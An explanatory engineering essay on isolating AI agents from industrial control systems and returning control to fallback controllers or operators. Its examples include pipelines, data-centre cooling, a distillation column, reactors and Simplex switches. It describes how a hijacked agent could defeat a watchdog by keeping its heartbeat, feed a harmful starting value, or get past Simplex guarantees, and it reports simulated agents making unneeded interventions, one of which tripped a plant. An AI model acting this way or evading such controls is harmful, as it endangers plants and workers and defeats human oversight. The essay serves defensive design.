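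Blount said that even a one percent chance of a compromised control system justified a shutdown. Taken literally, this implies that an intruder in the controls would do at least a hundred times as much harm as the shutdown. That could well be true in the first hour, when a shutdown delays some deliveries and an intruder might burst a pipe. It is less clearly true by the fourth day, when petrol stations are empty and investigators know more. I think most engineers would agree that Colonial was right to stop while it had so little information, but operators need to review this kind of precaution as the harm from the shutdown grows and evidence comes in.

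The pipeline stayed down until Wednesday afternoon. Its only previous complete stop had lasted a couple of hours at the turn of the millennium, when the company was worried about computer clocks. One senator said nearly 16,000 petrol stations had no fuel. Prices rose, some drivers fought in queues, and others filled rubbish bags with petrol. The authorities let tanker drivers work longer hours and carry heavier loads. Blount said that his main concern on the first day was fuel for ambulances and other emergency services, and that a longer stop would have raised concerns about jet fuel at airports.

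Stopping was much safer for Colonial's equipment than it would have been for Hydro's smelters, because fuel can sit in a closed pipe for days. Most of the harm fell on people who depended on the deliveries, so a risk assessment limited to the pipeline would have missed it.

### Why Colonial did not run the pipeline by hand

Colonial shut down because of the risk of an intruder, but the shutdown lasted so long partly because the company could not restart safely without certain business systems, which were still encrypted. It paid a ransom of $4.4 million on 8 May for the decryption key, which Blount described as useful but imperfect. The company also had good back-ups, but its consultants needed days to work through them. A month later, Colonial was only just bringing seven finance systems back.

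Colonial operated small sections of the pipeline manually to relieve the shortage, but could not run enough of it this way to replace normal service. Its operations team considered running the whole line manually and concluded that repairing the business systems would be quicker.

Staffing was probably one reason. Colonial had about 950 employees, or one for roughly every six miles of pipeline (Blount, 2021, *Testimony of Joseph Blount*). That includes managers and more than 100 people in IT, and manual operation continues through the night, so far fewer would be available at any moment. Even when stopped, the pipeline needed workers in the field, because Colonial kept it under pressure to restart faster and had to read gauges to check that the pressure stayed within the rules.

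Manual operation also depended on experienced staff. Blount told the senators that many of the people who once ran such pipelines manually had retired or were about to. Colonial could run its small sections manually because it "still had that last bit of that generation". The company had held cyberattack exercises before 2021, but tabletop exercises do not show how many valves a company can staff.

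### What manual operation requires

The tank from the first section illustrates how much labour manual operation can require. Suppose its PLC is out of action and the inlet valve stays in its last position. If the downstream process slows as before, the liquid reaches the float switch after 18 minutes, so someone has to return to the valve more often than that. A worker who needs three minutes to walk to a tank, read its level and adjust its valve could cover at most six such tanks, with no time for breaks or for dealing with other problems. One PLC could control all six and check them many times a second.

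The worker also needs a local control, such as a handwheel on a motor-driven valve, but some plants have removed these controls or put them where nobody can reach them safely. The worker must also be able to read the level at the tank, on a gauge that works without the isolated system. Colonial's field gauges met this condition. A control room display may not meet it if its readings travel over the same route as the agent's traffic.

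Someone taking over the tank also has to know that its level should be 3 metres and which valve to close first in an emergency. If these procedures are stored on a company server, ransomware or network isolation can make them inaccessible when people need them. Paper copies avoid this problem if somebody replaces them when the plant changes.

The full list applies when the agent commands equipment directly, or when the security team must also cut off the PLC because an intruder may have reached it. If the agent only wrote setpoints, the operator just has to choose sensible targets.

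### Whether people keep the skill

Hydro's smelter workers could fall back on manual methods that at least some of them knew. Operators who have worked beside an AI agent for years may have no such methods. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes this problem in process control. Automation takes over the routine work through which operators learn and practise, but leaves them responsible for the unusual situations that require the most skill.

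Experiments broadly support this. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, asked people to supervise a simulated process and deal with its faults. Some worked unaided and others had one of three automated aids. The aids improved performance while they were functioning, but people who had used the most highly automated one had difficulty when they had to return to manual control. Because the study used a simulation and a period that was short compared with a career, it shows that the effect can appear quickly but not how large it becomes in a plant.

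*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) combined 18 experiments. More automation generally improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. Performance after a failure was most likely to suffer when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information. An advisory agent that recommends a setpoint is already selecting actions, even though an operator enters every value. Requiring human approval may therefore preserve less operator skill than a plant's managers expect.

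Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 experienced airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. If the same holds in a plant, an operator will still be able to turn a valve after years without manual practice but may be slow to work out which one.

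The most direct evidence on AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The study was observational, and other changes at the centres may explain some of the drop. The drop is still worrying because the doctors were experienced and the comparison covered only a few months on each side.

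None of these studies tested plant operators who had lost an AI agent, and there seems to be no published trial that did. Pilots also get regular simulator sessions, which many plant operators do not. The evidence is good enough to reject the assumption that an operator can always take over, but not to determine how many months of working with an agent are too many.

### Taking over halfway through

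Even an operator with recent practice in manual control would need to know what the agent was doing. Suppose an agent has raised the tank's level to 4 metres because it predicts heavy demand at noon, and someone isolates the agent at eleven. The operator sees an unusually high level and no explanation. Lowering it would seem prudent, but the plant could run short of liquid an hour later. If an intruder had chosen the level, though, it would be wrong to leave it alone.

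A log like the one Joo and Kim's command gateway keeps would help here, if the operator can still read it after the isolation. The log may not show why the agent changed a setting or what it planned to do next, so the operator also needs a short list of settings known to be safe. With that list, the operator could return the tank to 3 metres and work out the noon demand separately.

Plants can test most of this before an emergency. They could disconnect the agent on an ordinary weekday, with extra staff present, and record how long the shift takes to get every loop under control and how many people it uses. The result would apply only to that shift and that state of the plant, so the exercise has to be repeated at night and with less experienced crews. If the crew needs 25 minutes and the tank allows 18, more training might make the crew fast enough, but until then the plant can't rely on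 people as its fallback controller.

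## Handing control back: AI at Google's data centres and at a Japanese chemical plant

If a crew can't take over as quickly as the process requires, a conventional controller has to do so automatically. Two groups of companies have described how this works with AI that controlled real equipment. Google used a learned controller to cool its data centres, and a synthetic rubber maker in Japan has used another on a distillation column since 2022. Neither controller is a language model, and both designs are several years old, but newer kinds of agent have been used much less in working plants.

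### Cooling at Google and in two other buildings

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which data-centre operators then entered by hand. The operators found this too laborious, so the companies let the system act directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it worked. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud read thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discarded any action that it was unsure about or that broke the operators' limits, and sent the best remaining one to the data centre. The local control system checked the commands against its own limits before carrying them out. Google reported energy savings of 12% at launch and around 30% nine months later, compared with earlier performance.

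Operators could leave AI mode at any time, and the system left it automatically after breaking a safety limit. The on-site rules then took over. Gamble and Gao mention a "neutral state" and a smooth transfer but explain neither.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related system in much more detail. DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane tested it for three months each on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the AI chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. It used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other than Trane's rule-based controller, even though engineers had improved that controller's rules beforehand.

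The AI had to respect 59 limits on its commands, such as a maximum temperature setting for a chiller, and could always do so by discarding any command outside them. Another 24 limits applied to readings, such as the actual water temperature. The AI could only predict these readings, so it sometimes broke the limits, as did control by Trane's rules.

The conventional controller ran each building by default. The AI sent recommendations, and the building accepted them only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the conventional controller if the AI broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce a command. The AI team and Trane could also disable the AI by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again to restore its control. This arrangement suits isolation well because the AI had control only by permission, which could be withdrawn without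 its help.

The limits themselves could cause a handback, because some of them conflicted and in some five-minute cycles left the AI with no permitted command. A plant that adds limits to make its agent safer may therefore have more handbacks, and its fallback controller has to be ready to take over.

The researchers also switched controllers every day to compare them in similar weather, so each building went through dozens of handovers. They excluded the two hours of data after each handover to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results. The two hours were a choice for the analysis, not a measured settling time, but they suggest that an AI's last commands can affect a building well after the AI stops controlling it.

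Some of those commands contained hidden corrections. In one case, a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the one in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced water at 45°F. If someone had isolated the AI, left the setting at 47°F and later recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, the supply would have warmed to 47°F and exceeded the limit.

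These projects did not clearly lead to wide use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence from the two buildings as coming from field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It also doesn't count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, though Luo and colleagues call their core algorithm similar to the one used there. This distinction doesn't affect handback, because a local controller can treat any outside program the same way.

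### The distillation column in Yokkaichi

The Japanese project has lasted longer. A plant in Yokkaichi, formerly owned by the chemical company JSR and now by ENEOS Materials, distils butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves on one column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. According to Yokogawa (2022), conventional controllers could not do this job.

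Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning controller on a simulator of the column. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted. The AI then set the valves directly for 35 days (840 hours) in January and February 2022. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the plant formally adopted the controller after nearly a year of testing, in which it used 40% less steam than manual control. The controller kept working after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown.

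By 2026, the AI had been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems, according to an ENEOS manager in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa sponsored that coverage, and all the performance figures come from Yokogawa and ENEOS. Still, four years of use by a customer is good evidence that the controller works on this column.

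Fixed rules limit the AI's commands, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stay active. Operators can also stop the AI. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's team says that they can then "go back to normal DCS [distributed control system] operation". But the DCS had never controlled these two valves automatically, so operators would presumably adjust them by hand.

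That may be harder than it was before 2022. The same team says that a person can't operate both valves at once and that the AI sometimes moves them in ways no human would think of. An operator who stops the AI could therefore find the valves in unfamiliar positions and have perhaps 15 minutes before the column needs another adjustment.

The 840-hour run included no manual takeover, which is a good result for the controller but means the run did not test handback. Operators phoned a member of the team several times during those weeks to ask whether they could stop the AI. They had the means to stop it but seem to have been unsure whether they had the authority, which a plant should settle before an emergency.

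### Language-model agents since 2025

Researchers have since tried language models on similar jobs, mostly in simulation, though *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) includes tests on a small physical greenhouse. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, a language model controlled a simulated process about as well as a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, the standard industrial type, but it sometimes failed to follow instructions. This result gives little reason to replace a cheap, predictable PID controller with a language model.

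Most designs therefore put the language model above conventional controllers. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of heating and cooling applications, goes further, recommending that language models only give advice in closed-loop control, with fixed limits and a fallback controller outside the model. *ThermoLLM* (2026) gives the model more authority, letting it set temperatures in a simulated building every 15 minutes. If the model's answer is invalid or the request to it fails, a rule-based controller immediately supplies the settings.

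Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, tested agents on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. The agents could change setpoints and activate prepared protective functions, but they could not command valves. The plant tripped in 15 of 39 runs with only the basic controllers, and in none with Claude Sonnet-5 at high reasoning effort. Conventional advanced control also avoided every trip. A fixed table of rules kept the plant within its limits as well as the model did, but was much worse at naming the fault.

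Across four model configurations, the agents had 3 trips in 156 runs. They also intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that needed no action, and one of those interventions caused a trip.

Removing the program that checked each command made no difference to Sonnet-5's results at high effort. Checks mattered more in *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), which simulated 20 fault scenarios on a reactor and distillation column. A small model, Llama 3.2 3B, ended with 13 plant stops when nothing checked its commands, 7 when fixed rules did, and 15 when another language model did. Isolation plans have to allow for a hijacked agent, which could behave worse than any of these models, so the results favour fixed rules in the command gateway even if a good agent rarely needs them.

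Isolating these agents would leave the basic control loops running, but the agents' changes would also stay in place. Alhazmi's agent ran one feed about 19% lower than the conventional advanced controller did, and once the agent had activated protective functions, they stayed on for the rest of the run. The main results compare plants with and without a working agent, so they don't show what happens if someone removes the agent partway through, such as after two of the four or so corrections it typically made.

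### Handback step by step

The tank from the earlier sections can show what a complete handback involves. Suppose the agent commands the inlet valve directly and the PLC has its own level controller on standby. The times below are illustrative.

1. The agent's server raises a counter in the PLC by one every second. A changing number is a better heartbeat than a fixed "on" signal, which may stay on after the program crashes.
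2. When the counter has not changed for five seconds, the PLC's watchdog expires.
3. The PLC and the command gateway stop accepting the agent's commands until a person resets them. Otherwise an agent that recovered ten seconds later would compete with the fallback controller for the valve.
4. The PLC chooses a starting value for the standby controller.
5. The standby controller takes over the valve. If this causes no jump in the signal to the valve, engineers call it bumpless transfer.
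6. The operator gets an alarm that gives the reason for the handback, the agent's last commands and the controller now in charge.

How long the watchdog should wait depends on the process and on how disruptive false alarms would be. The heartbeat also has to be separate from the commands. Google's system sent new commands every five minutes, so a watchdog that monitored only commands would have to wait longer than that to detect a failure.

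A watchdog responds only when the agent's heartbeat stops, and a hijacked agent can keep sending it. Suppose a security team blocks the agent's valve commands at the gateway but forgets the heartbeat, which uses another route. The heartbeat counter keeps rising, so the PLC keeps waiting for the blocked commands and nothing controls the level. Blocking the agent at the gateway should therefore start the handback directly, even if the heartbeat continues.

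### How the starting value causes a jump

The standby controller on the tank is of a common type called PI. Vyas and Mercangöz give its formula, which in simplified form is:

*valve opening = bias + gain × error + integral term*

The error is the setpoint minus the measured level. The integral term adds up past errors, so it gradually settles at the valve opening needed to hold the level. In this example, the bias is zero, the gain is 40 percentage points per metre and the integral time is 15 minutes. A steady error of 0.1 metres therefore changes the integral term by 4 percentage points every 15 minutes.

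The agent takes over at night, when the downstream process draws 12 cubic metres an hour. The inlet valve passes 60 cubic metres an hour when fully open, so it is 20% open and the PI controller's integral term is 20. By noon the draw is 30, and the agent holds the valve at 50% and the level at exactly 3 metres. If the agent then fails and the integral term has stayed at 20 all morning, the controller calculates 0 + 40 × 0 + 20 and moves the valve from 50% to 20%. The inflow drops by 18 cubic metres an hour, and the level starts to fall by 15 centimetres a minute. It falls to about 2.5 metres over nine minutes before the integral term catches up, even though nothing is wrong with the plant, the sensor or the controller's settings.

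The jump can be bigger if the standby controller keeps integrating while it isn't controlling the valve. Suppose it starts the morning with the right value of 50, but the agent holds the level at 3.2 metres while the standby controller's setpoint is still 3. The error stays at −0.2 metres, so the integral term falls by 8 points every 15 minutes. After about 80 minutes the controller's calculated output reaches zero, and a handback at that point would shut the valve completely.

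The remedy is to choose the integral term that reproduces the current valve opening:

*integral term = current opening − bias − gain × error*

In the first example this gives 50. In the second it gives 50 − 40 × (−0.2) = 58, so the valve starts at 50% and the controller then brings the level down gradually. The PLC can repeat this calculation throughout the standby period, a practice engineers call tracking.

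More complicated controllers need more than one number to take over smoothly. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) describes filling the controller's memory with recent measurements and commands before closing the loop. In *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025), the incoming controller starts from the internal state that best reproduces the turbine's actual last input and output. Another solution is a controller that calculates only the change in its output. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) shows smooth switches between two controllers of this kind, even while the process is still responding to an earlier change.

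Bumpless transfer assumes that the agent's last command was reasonable. Suppose instead that an intruder has used the agent to open the inlet fully, and the level has already reached 4 metres. The table compares the starting values, again assuming a draw of 30 cubic metres an hour and a valve that moves instantly.

| Situation at handback | Integral term | Valve opening just after | Level afterwards |
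|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: valve 50% open, level 3 m | 20, left over from the night | 20% | Dips to about 2.5 m, then recovers |
| Normal: valve 50% open, level 3 m | 50, matched to the valve | 50% | Stays at 3 m |
| Hijacked: valve fully open, level 4 m | 140, matched to the valve | 100% | Reaches the float switch at 4.5 m in 3 minutes |
| Hijacked: valve fully open, level 4 m | 50, a known good value | 10% | Falls at once and settles at 3 m |

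With the hijacked agent, the smooth transfer leads to a trip that the sudden transfer prevents. A plant therefore needs at least two ways to hand back control. After a crash or a lost connection, the fallback controller can usually start from the current valve position. After a suspected hijacking, it should start from a value that engineers have chosen in advance for the present load, and the equipment must tolerate the jump.

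### The Simplex architecture

A good starting value doesn't help if the fallback controller takes over too late. The Simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s, addresses this problem. As *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains, it combines an unverified advanced controller with a simple one certified in advance. A switch, also certified, selects which of them controls the plant. The fallback controller can be as simple as a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, which Auto GCAS uses to keep aircraft from flying into the ground, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

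The switch has to act while the trusted controller can still recover. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit. The recoverable region is a smaller set of admissible states. If the trusted controller takes over anywhere in this region, it can keep the plant there indefinitely.

For overflow, every tank level below 4.5 metres is admissible. But a motor-driven inlet valve takes time to close. If it takes two minutes from fully open, another cubic metre of liquid enters while it closes, and in the worst case, where the downstream process draws nothing, the level rises by half a metre. With the valve fully open, the recoverable region therefore ends at 4.0 metres, and a level of 4.1 is admissible but not recoverable. This limit depends on how far the valve is open. At 20% open, closing it raises the level by only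 2 centimetres, so the region extends to 4.48 metres.

The switch also needs a margin for what the agent can do before the next check. A common method is to shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the plant can move in that time. With the inlet fully open and no draw, the level rises by half a metre a minute. If the switch checks once a minute, it has to take control from the agent at 3.5 metres. If it checks every second, it can wait until about 3.99 metres, so more frequent checks leave the agent much more freedom.

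This design is especially useful for isolation. As long as the switch keeps the plant inside the recoverable region, a security team can cut off the agent at any moment, without having to understand the process, and the trusted controller will keep the plant safe.

However, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the trusted controller and the switch both run correctly, and that the original design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. As with the plant's safety system, if both controllers and the switch share a part, such as a computer or a level sensor, it can fail for all three at once. *S3A* (2012) uses Simplex to protect against malware in the advanced controller and cites Stuxnet, which reprogrammed a PLC. An intruder who can reprogram the PLC that runs the trusted controller can also defeat the guarantee.

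The recoverable region is also only as accurate as the engineers' knowledge of the plant. If dirt slows the tank's valve so that it takes four minutes to close, the level can rise by a metre, and a takeover at 3.9 metres comes too late even though the switch worked as designed. Bumpless transfer can break the guarantee too. The calculation for the tank assumes that the trusted controller starts closing the valve immediately, so the recoverable region is smaller if the controller starts from the agent's last opening and closes the valve gradually.

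Even calculating the region is difficult for a large plant. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the way engineers describe the recoverable region limits how good the switch can be. Cautious approximations take control away from the agent more often than necessary. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance certification of the fallback controller with checks during operation. In its case study, this method prevented collisions between simulated F-16 aircraft even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

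Alhazmi's command checker resembles a Simplex switch but gives weaker assurance. It simulated six hours of operation with and without each proposed change, using a plant model that did not include the actual disturbance. In two of the three trips, the agent caused the problem through a series of changes that each passed the check. A Simplex switch would instead check whether the fallback controller could still recover from the plant's present state, however the plant got there.

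### Why handback can't rely on the agent

When a stop is planned and the agent is working properly, it is probably best to let the agent hand over control itself. It has the details of the task in progress, so it could finish the current step, return the settings to normal and pass its plan to the next controller.

In an emergency, the agent may have crashed, or the network may have failed before the agent's last message arrived. A hijacked agent can send false information. For example, if the PLC accepts the integral term from the agent, an intruder can choose a value that opens the valve just after the agent loses control of it. Even an agent that hasn't been hijacked may be wrong about the state of the plant, and that may be the reason for isolating the agent.

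The methods for bumpless transfer don't need the agent's help because they use the measured level, the actual valve position and recent commands, all of which the PLC can record itself. The only information that the agent alone might have is its plan, and the gateway's log can preserve some of it if the agent has to give a reason with each command.

A sensible compromise is to ask the agent to stop and give it a short deadline. If it hasn't stopped after, say, 30 seconds, the gateway blocks it and the fallback controller takes over. If operators suspect an intruder, they should block the agent immediately, because asking first would give the intruder 30 seconds' warning.

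Returning control to the agent needs similar care. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a version of Simplex in which the switch can give control back once the system is safe and stable. This is reasonable after a brief fault, but a stable tank is no evidence that an intruder has gone, so a manual switch like the one in Trane's buildings is better after a hijacking.

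### Fallback controllers that nobody uses

A serious objection to relying on a fallback controller is that it can become unreliable while unused. Its settings may suit the plant as it was three years ago, and its sensors may have drifted. Engineers who modify the plant may check that the agent still works but forget to check the fallback. A fallback that drives the valve badly could do more harm than the agent it replaces, and engineers might not discover the problem until an emergency.

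The obvious way to keep a fallback reliable is to use it regularly. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, the conventional controller ran each building every second day, so a fault in it would probably have shown up quickly. That schedule gives up half of the AI's savings, but a plant can use the fallback much less often. If an AI saves 9% of a building's energy, running the conventional controller one day in 30 reduces the saving to 8.7%. At Yokkaichi, where the fallback seems to be a person, one eight-hour shift of manual control a month would take up about 1% of the column's operating time and give the operators practice.

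Routine use of the fallback may not reveal the conditions in which it is too weak. Alhazmi's basic controllers handled everyday disturbances, but the plant tripped in all 15 runs with severe ones. In one of these scenarios, the pressure alarm came after 2.9 hours and the plant tripped at about 6 hours, which would have given operators around three hours to step in. Plants can test such cases on a simulator and record the conditions in which isolating the agent also requires extra staff or lower output. If the fallback fails a test, the agent should lose its write access until someone repairs the fallback, because the plant no longer has a safe way to cut the agent off.

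## Two worked examples: an agent on a chemical reactor and an agent on a robot cell

How fast a fallback has to act depends on the equipment. The reactor and robot cell below are hypothetical, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. People have several minutes to respond to a problem in the reactor, but it keeps producing heat after a shutdown. The robot can stop in less than a second, which is too short for a person to decide what to do.

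### A reactor that loses its agent

A stirred reactor holds seven or eight tonnes of an organic liquid. It takes 15,000 kilojoules of heat to warm the contents by 1 kelvin (K), or 1°C. A feed flows in continuously and reacts, giving off 300 kilowatts (kW) of heat. The agent reads the temperature and writes the setpoint for the coolant flow, and a PLC holds the flow at that value. The coolant also removes 300 kW, so the temperature stays steady. The safety limit is 15 K above normal.

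Reactions speed up as they get warmer. The UK Health and Safety Executive's leaflet *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway* (2014) gives the rule of thumb that heat generation doubles with every 10°C rise. By this rule, the reactor gives off 300 × 2^(θ/10) kW at θ kelvin above its normal temperature, which is 600 kW at 10 K and about 850 kW at the limit.

Suppose someone isolates the agent and the PLC's program reads the missing setpoint as zero. The coolant stops, and all the heat stays in the liquid. The time for each small rise in temperature is the heat needed for that rise divided by the rate at which the reaction supplies it. Adding up these times from 0 to 15 K gives:

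t = ∫₀¹⁵ 15,000 / (300 × 2^(θ/10)) dθ = 50 × (10 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−1.5)) ≈ 466 seconds

The reactor reaches its limit in about 7.8 minutes. At a constant 300 kW, it would have taken 12.5 minutes. The first 5 K take 3.5 minutes, and the last 5 K take 1.8 minutes.

Now suppose that the PLC holds the last setpoint instead. The coolant still removes 300 kW, so at first nothing happens. Then a more concentrated feed arrives and raises the heat release at normal temperature to 360 kW. The agent would have increased the coolant flow, but it is no longer connected. Only the surplus heat warms the liquid:

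t = ∫₀¹⁵ 15,000 / (360 × 2^(θ/10) − 300) dθ = (500 / ln 2) × ln[(360 − 300 × 2^(−1.5)) / 60] ≈ 1,041 seconds

This is about 17.3 minutes, but the temperature rise looks harmless for most of that time. After five minutes the reactor is only 1.6 K too warm, which an operator might take for ordinary drift. The first 5 K of warming takes 10.8 minutes, and the last 5 K takes 2.3 minutes.

The 17.3 minutes start when the feed changes, which may be hours after the isolation. A security team that watched the reactor for half an hour and saw a steady temperature could wrongly conclude that the isolation was safe.

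The second calculation assumes a fixed cooling duty of 300 kW at any temperature. In reality, heat removal rises linearly with temperature while heat production rises exponentially, as the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) explains. If the coolant is 30 K colder than the reactor, each extra degree adds 10 kW of cooling, and the reactor reaches the limit after about 21 minutes. With a larger cooling surface and coolant only 10 K colder, each degree adds 30 kW, and the time grows to about 45 minutes. Assuming a fixed duty therefore underestimates the time available, but other simplifications overestimate it, such as ignoring any second reaction that starts at a higher temperature.

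### Process safety time

IEC 61511 defines process safety time as the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event if the safety function does not act, as quoted in Primatech's *Changes in the second edition of IEC 61511*. With the 15 K limit as the hazardous event, the reactor's process safety time is 7.8 minutes in the first case and 17.3 minutes in the second.

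Some engineers start counting later. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note on safety instrumented functions (SIFs), counts from when the safety system trips, because the time of the original failure may be unknown. A table in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) separates the time before the trip point from the time left after it. If the reactor trips at 5 K above normal, 4.3 minutes are left in the first case and 6.5 in the second. The slower case gives a safety system only about two minutes more, because most of its extra time passes before the trip.

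The available time has to cover detecting the problem, deciding what to do and doing it. The general safety standard IEC 61508, as quoted in Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*, requires that the interval between diagnostic tests plus the time to act be shorter than the process safety time. It doesn't count decision time separately, presumably because safety logic decides in a fraction of a second, but an operator may need minutes.

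Suppose an alarm sounds at 3 K above normal. The operator takes three minutes to find the cause and one minute to open the coolant valve fully, which removes 600 kW of heat. The valve must be fully open before the reaction gives off 600 kW, which happens before the reactor reaches its temperature limit. The table gives the times in minutes, counted from the disconnection in the first case and from the feed change in the second.

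| Event | Cooling drops to zero | Cooling stays at 300 kW, feed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds at 3 K | 2.3 | 8.0 |
| Half the process safety time has passed | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| Operator has opened the coolant fully | 6.3 | 12.0 |
| Full cooling stops being enough | 6.0 | 13.2 |
| Reactor reaches its limit if nobody acts | 7.8 | 17.3 |

In the first case, the operator finishes a minute and a half before the temperature would otherwise have reached the limit, but by then the coolant alone can't stop the rise. The temperature keeps rising slowly and reaches the limit about 12 minutes later unless someone also stops the feed. In the second case, the operator succeeds with about a minute to spare.

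An alarm triggered by the loss of the agent's heartbeat would help more than a faster operator. If it sounds ten seconds after the disconnection, the same operator has the coolant open after 4.2 minutes, well before the deadline. When the isolation is deliberate, the security team can save even more time by phoning the control room first, so that the operator knows about the disconnection and has decided how to respond before it happens.

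### The rule of half

The IEC 61511 clause read out in Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* requires each safety function to bring the process to a safe state within the process safety time. A common rule is that protection should respond within half that time, but the clause does not include this rule.

Dearden calls the rule "somewhat arbitrary" and tries to work out what it protects against. Valves begin to stick and deposits build up on sensors, so a safety system gets slower with age. If a system initially responds in half the available time, its response time can double before it responds too late. Doubling over ten years means slowing by about 7% a year, compounded, which he finds disconcertingly high for a good design. He suggests allowing 0.5% a year for logic and electrical devices and 2% for valves that handle clean fluids, and keeping the 7% for equipment that may foul, unless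 experience gives a better figure.

Another argument for a wide margin is that nobody knows the process safety time exactly, according to *Interlock System Response Time*, an engineers' forum page on Instrumentation Tools. A forum is a weak source, but the reactor example supports this argument. If the heat release doubled every 7 K instead of every 10 K, the reactor without coolant would reach its limit after 6.5 minutes, and full cooling would stop being enough after 4.2 minutes instead of 6.0. A response within 3.9 minutes, half of the original estimate, would still be in time.

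The rule can also allow too much time. In the first case, if the coolant could remove at most 400 kW, it would no longer be enough after 3.0 minutes, so a response at 3.9 minutes would satisfy the rule but come too late to save the reactor. Engineers should therefore measure the margin to the last moment at which the protection still works.

The operator in the table misses the half-time mark in both cases. A watchdog that expires after 10 seconds and a coolant valve that opens in 30 seconds would meet it easily, so this reactor needs an automatic fallback.

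### Ordinary temperature control or a full trip

The milder fallback is an ordinary temperature loop in the PLC. If the coolant flow has stopped and the loop takes over after ten seconds, the reactor has warmed by only 0.2 K. In the second case, each degree of warming adds about 25 kW of reaction heat near the normal temperature, so the loop has to add more cooling per degree than that. A loop that adds 60 kW per degree stops the rise at about 1.8 K, and its integral term then brings the temperature back. The loop also needs a suitable starting value, as in any bumpless transfer.

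This keeps the plant running and avoids a restart, but it relies on the temperature sensor working, the cooling being sufficient and nobody having tampered with the feed. If an intruder may have changed the feed, or if the temperature is too high for full cooling to control, the plant needs a full trip, which on this reactor stops the feed, opens the coolant fully and keeps the stirrer running. HSE guidance also mentions emergency relief and quench systems as protection against runaway reactions. Relief lets material out before the vessel bursts, and a quench stops the reaction, for example by adding a cold liquid.

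Stopping the feed may not be enough if the vessel already holds a lot of unreacted feed. Warming the contents by 15 K takes 225,000 kJ, which the reaction normally releases in 12.5 minutes. If the vessel holds less than 12.5 minutes' worth of unreacted feed, this reaction cannot heat the contents to the limit after the feed stops, even without cooling. If it holds more, the trip also depends on the coolant.

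Stopping the stirrer can cause unreacted feed to build up. *What If Your Agitator Fails?* (2018), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes a German batch from 1993. Operators added caustic soda over several hours without noticing that the stirrer was off. The chemicals hardly mixed, so the batch needed heating when it should have needed cooling. When someone started the stirrer, the chemicals reacted, the temperature passed 160°C, and a second reaction began. A relief valve released 10 cubic metres of the contents, which contaminated nearby homes.

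In the example reactor, 12.5 minutes of feeding without stirring could build up enough material to reach the limit when the stirrer restarts. A temperature control loop could make this worse by reducing the coolant as the reaction slows and the liquid cools, leaving little cooling when the reaction resumes. The feed should therefore stop automatically whenever the stirrer does, and isolating the agent must not stop the stirrer. AIChE advises operators to get technical help before restarting a stirrer.

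### An emergency shutdown that an operator reversed

A real accident, again without AI, shows that ending an emergency shutdown, or trip, can be more dangerous than the trip itself. Mitsui Chemicals' *Resorcinol Plant Accident Investigation Committee Report* (2013) describes a reactor in Japan that was 36 hours into a 40-hour batch on 21 April 2012 when the site's steam supply failed. At 23:32, staff started an emergency shutdown. The shutdown cut off the reaction's air supply, switched to emergency cooling water and blew in nitrogen, which also kept the liquid moving. The reactor slowly began to cool.

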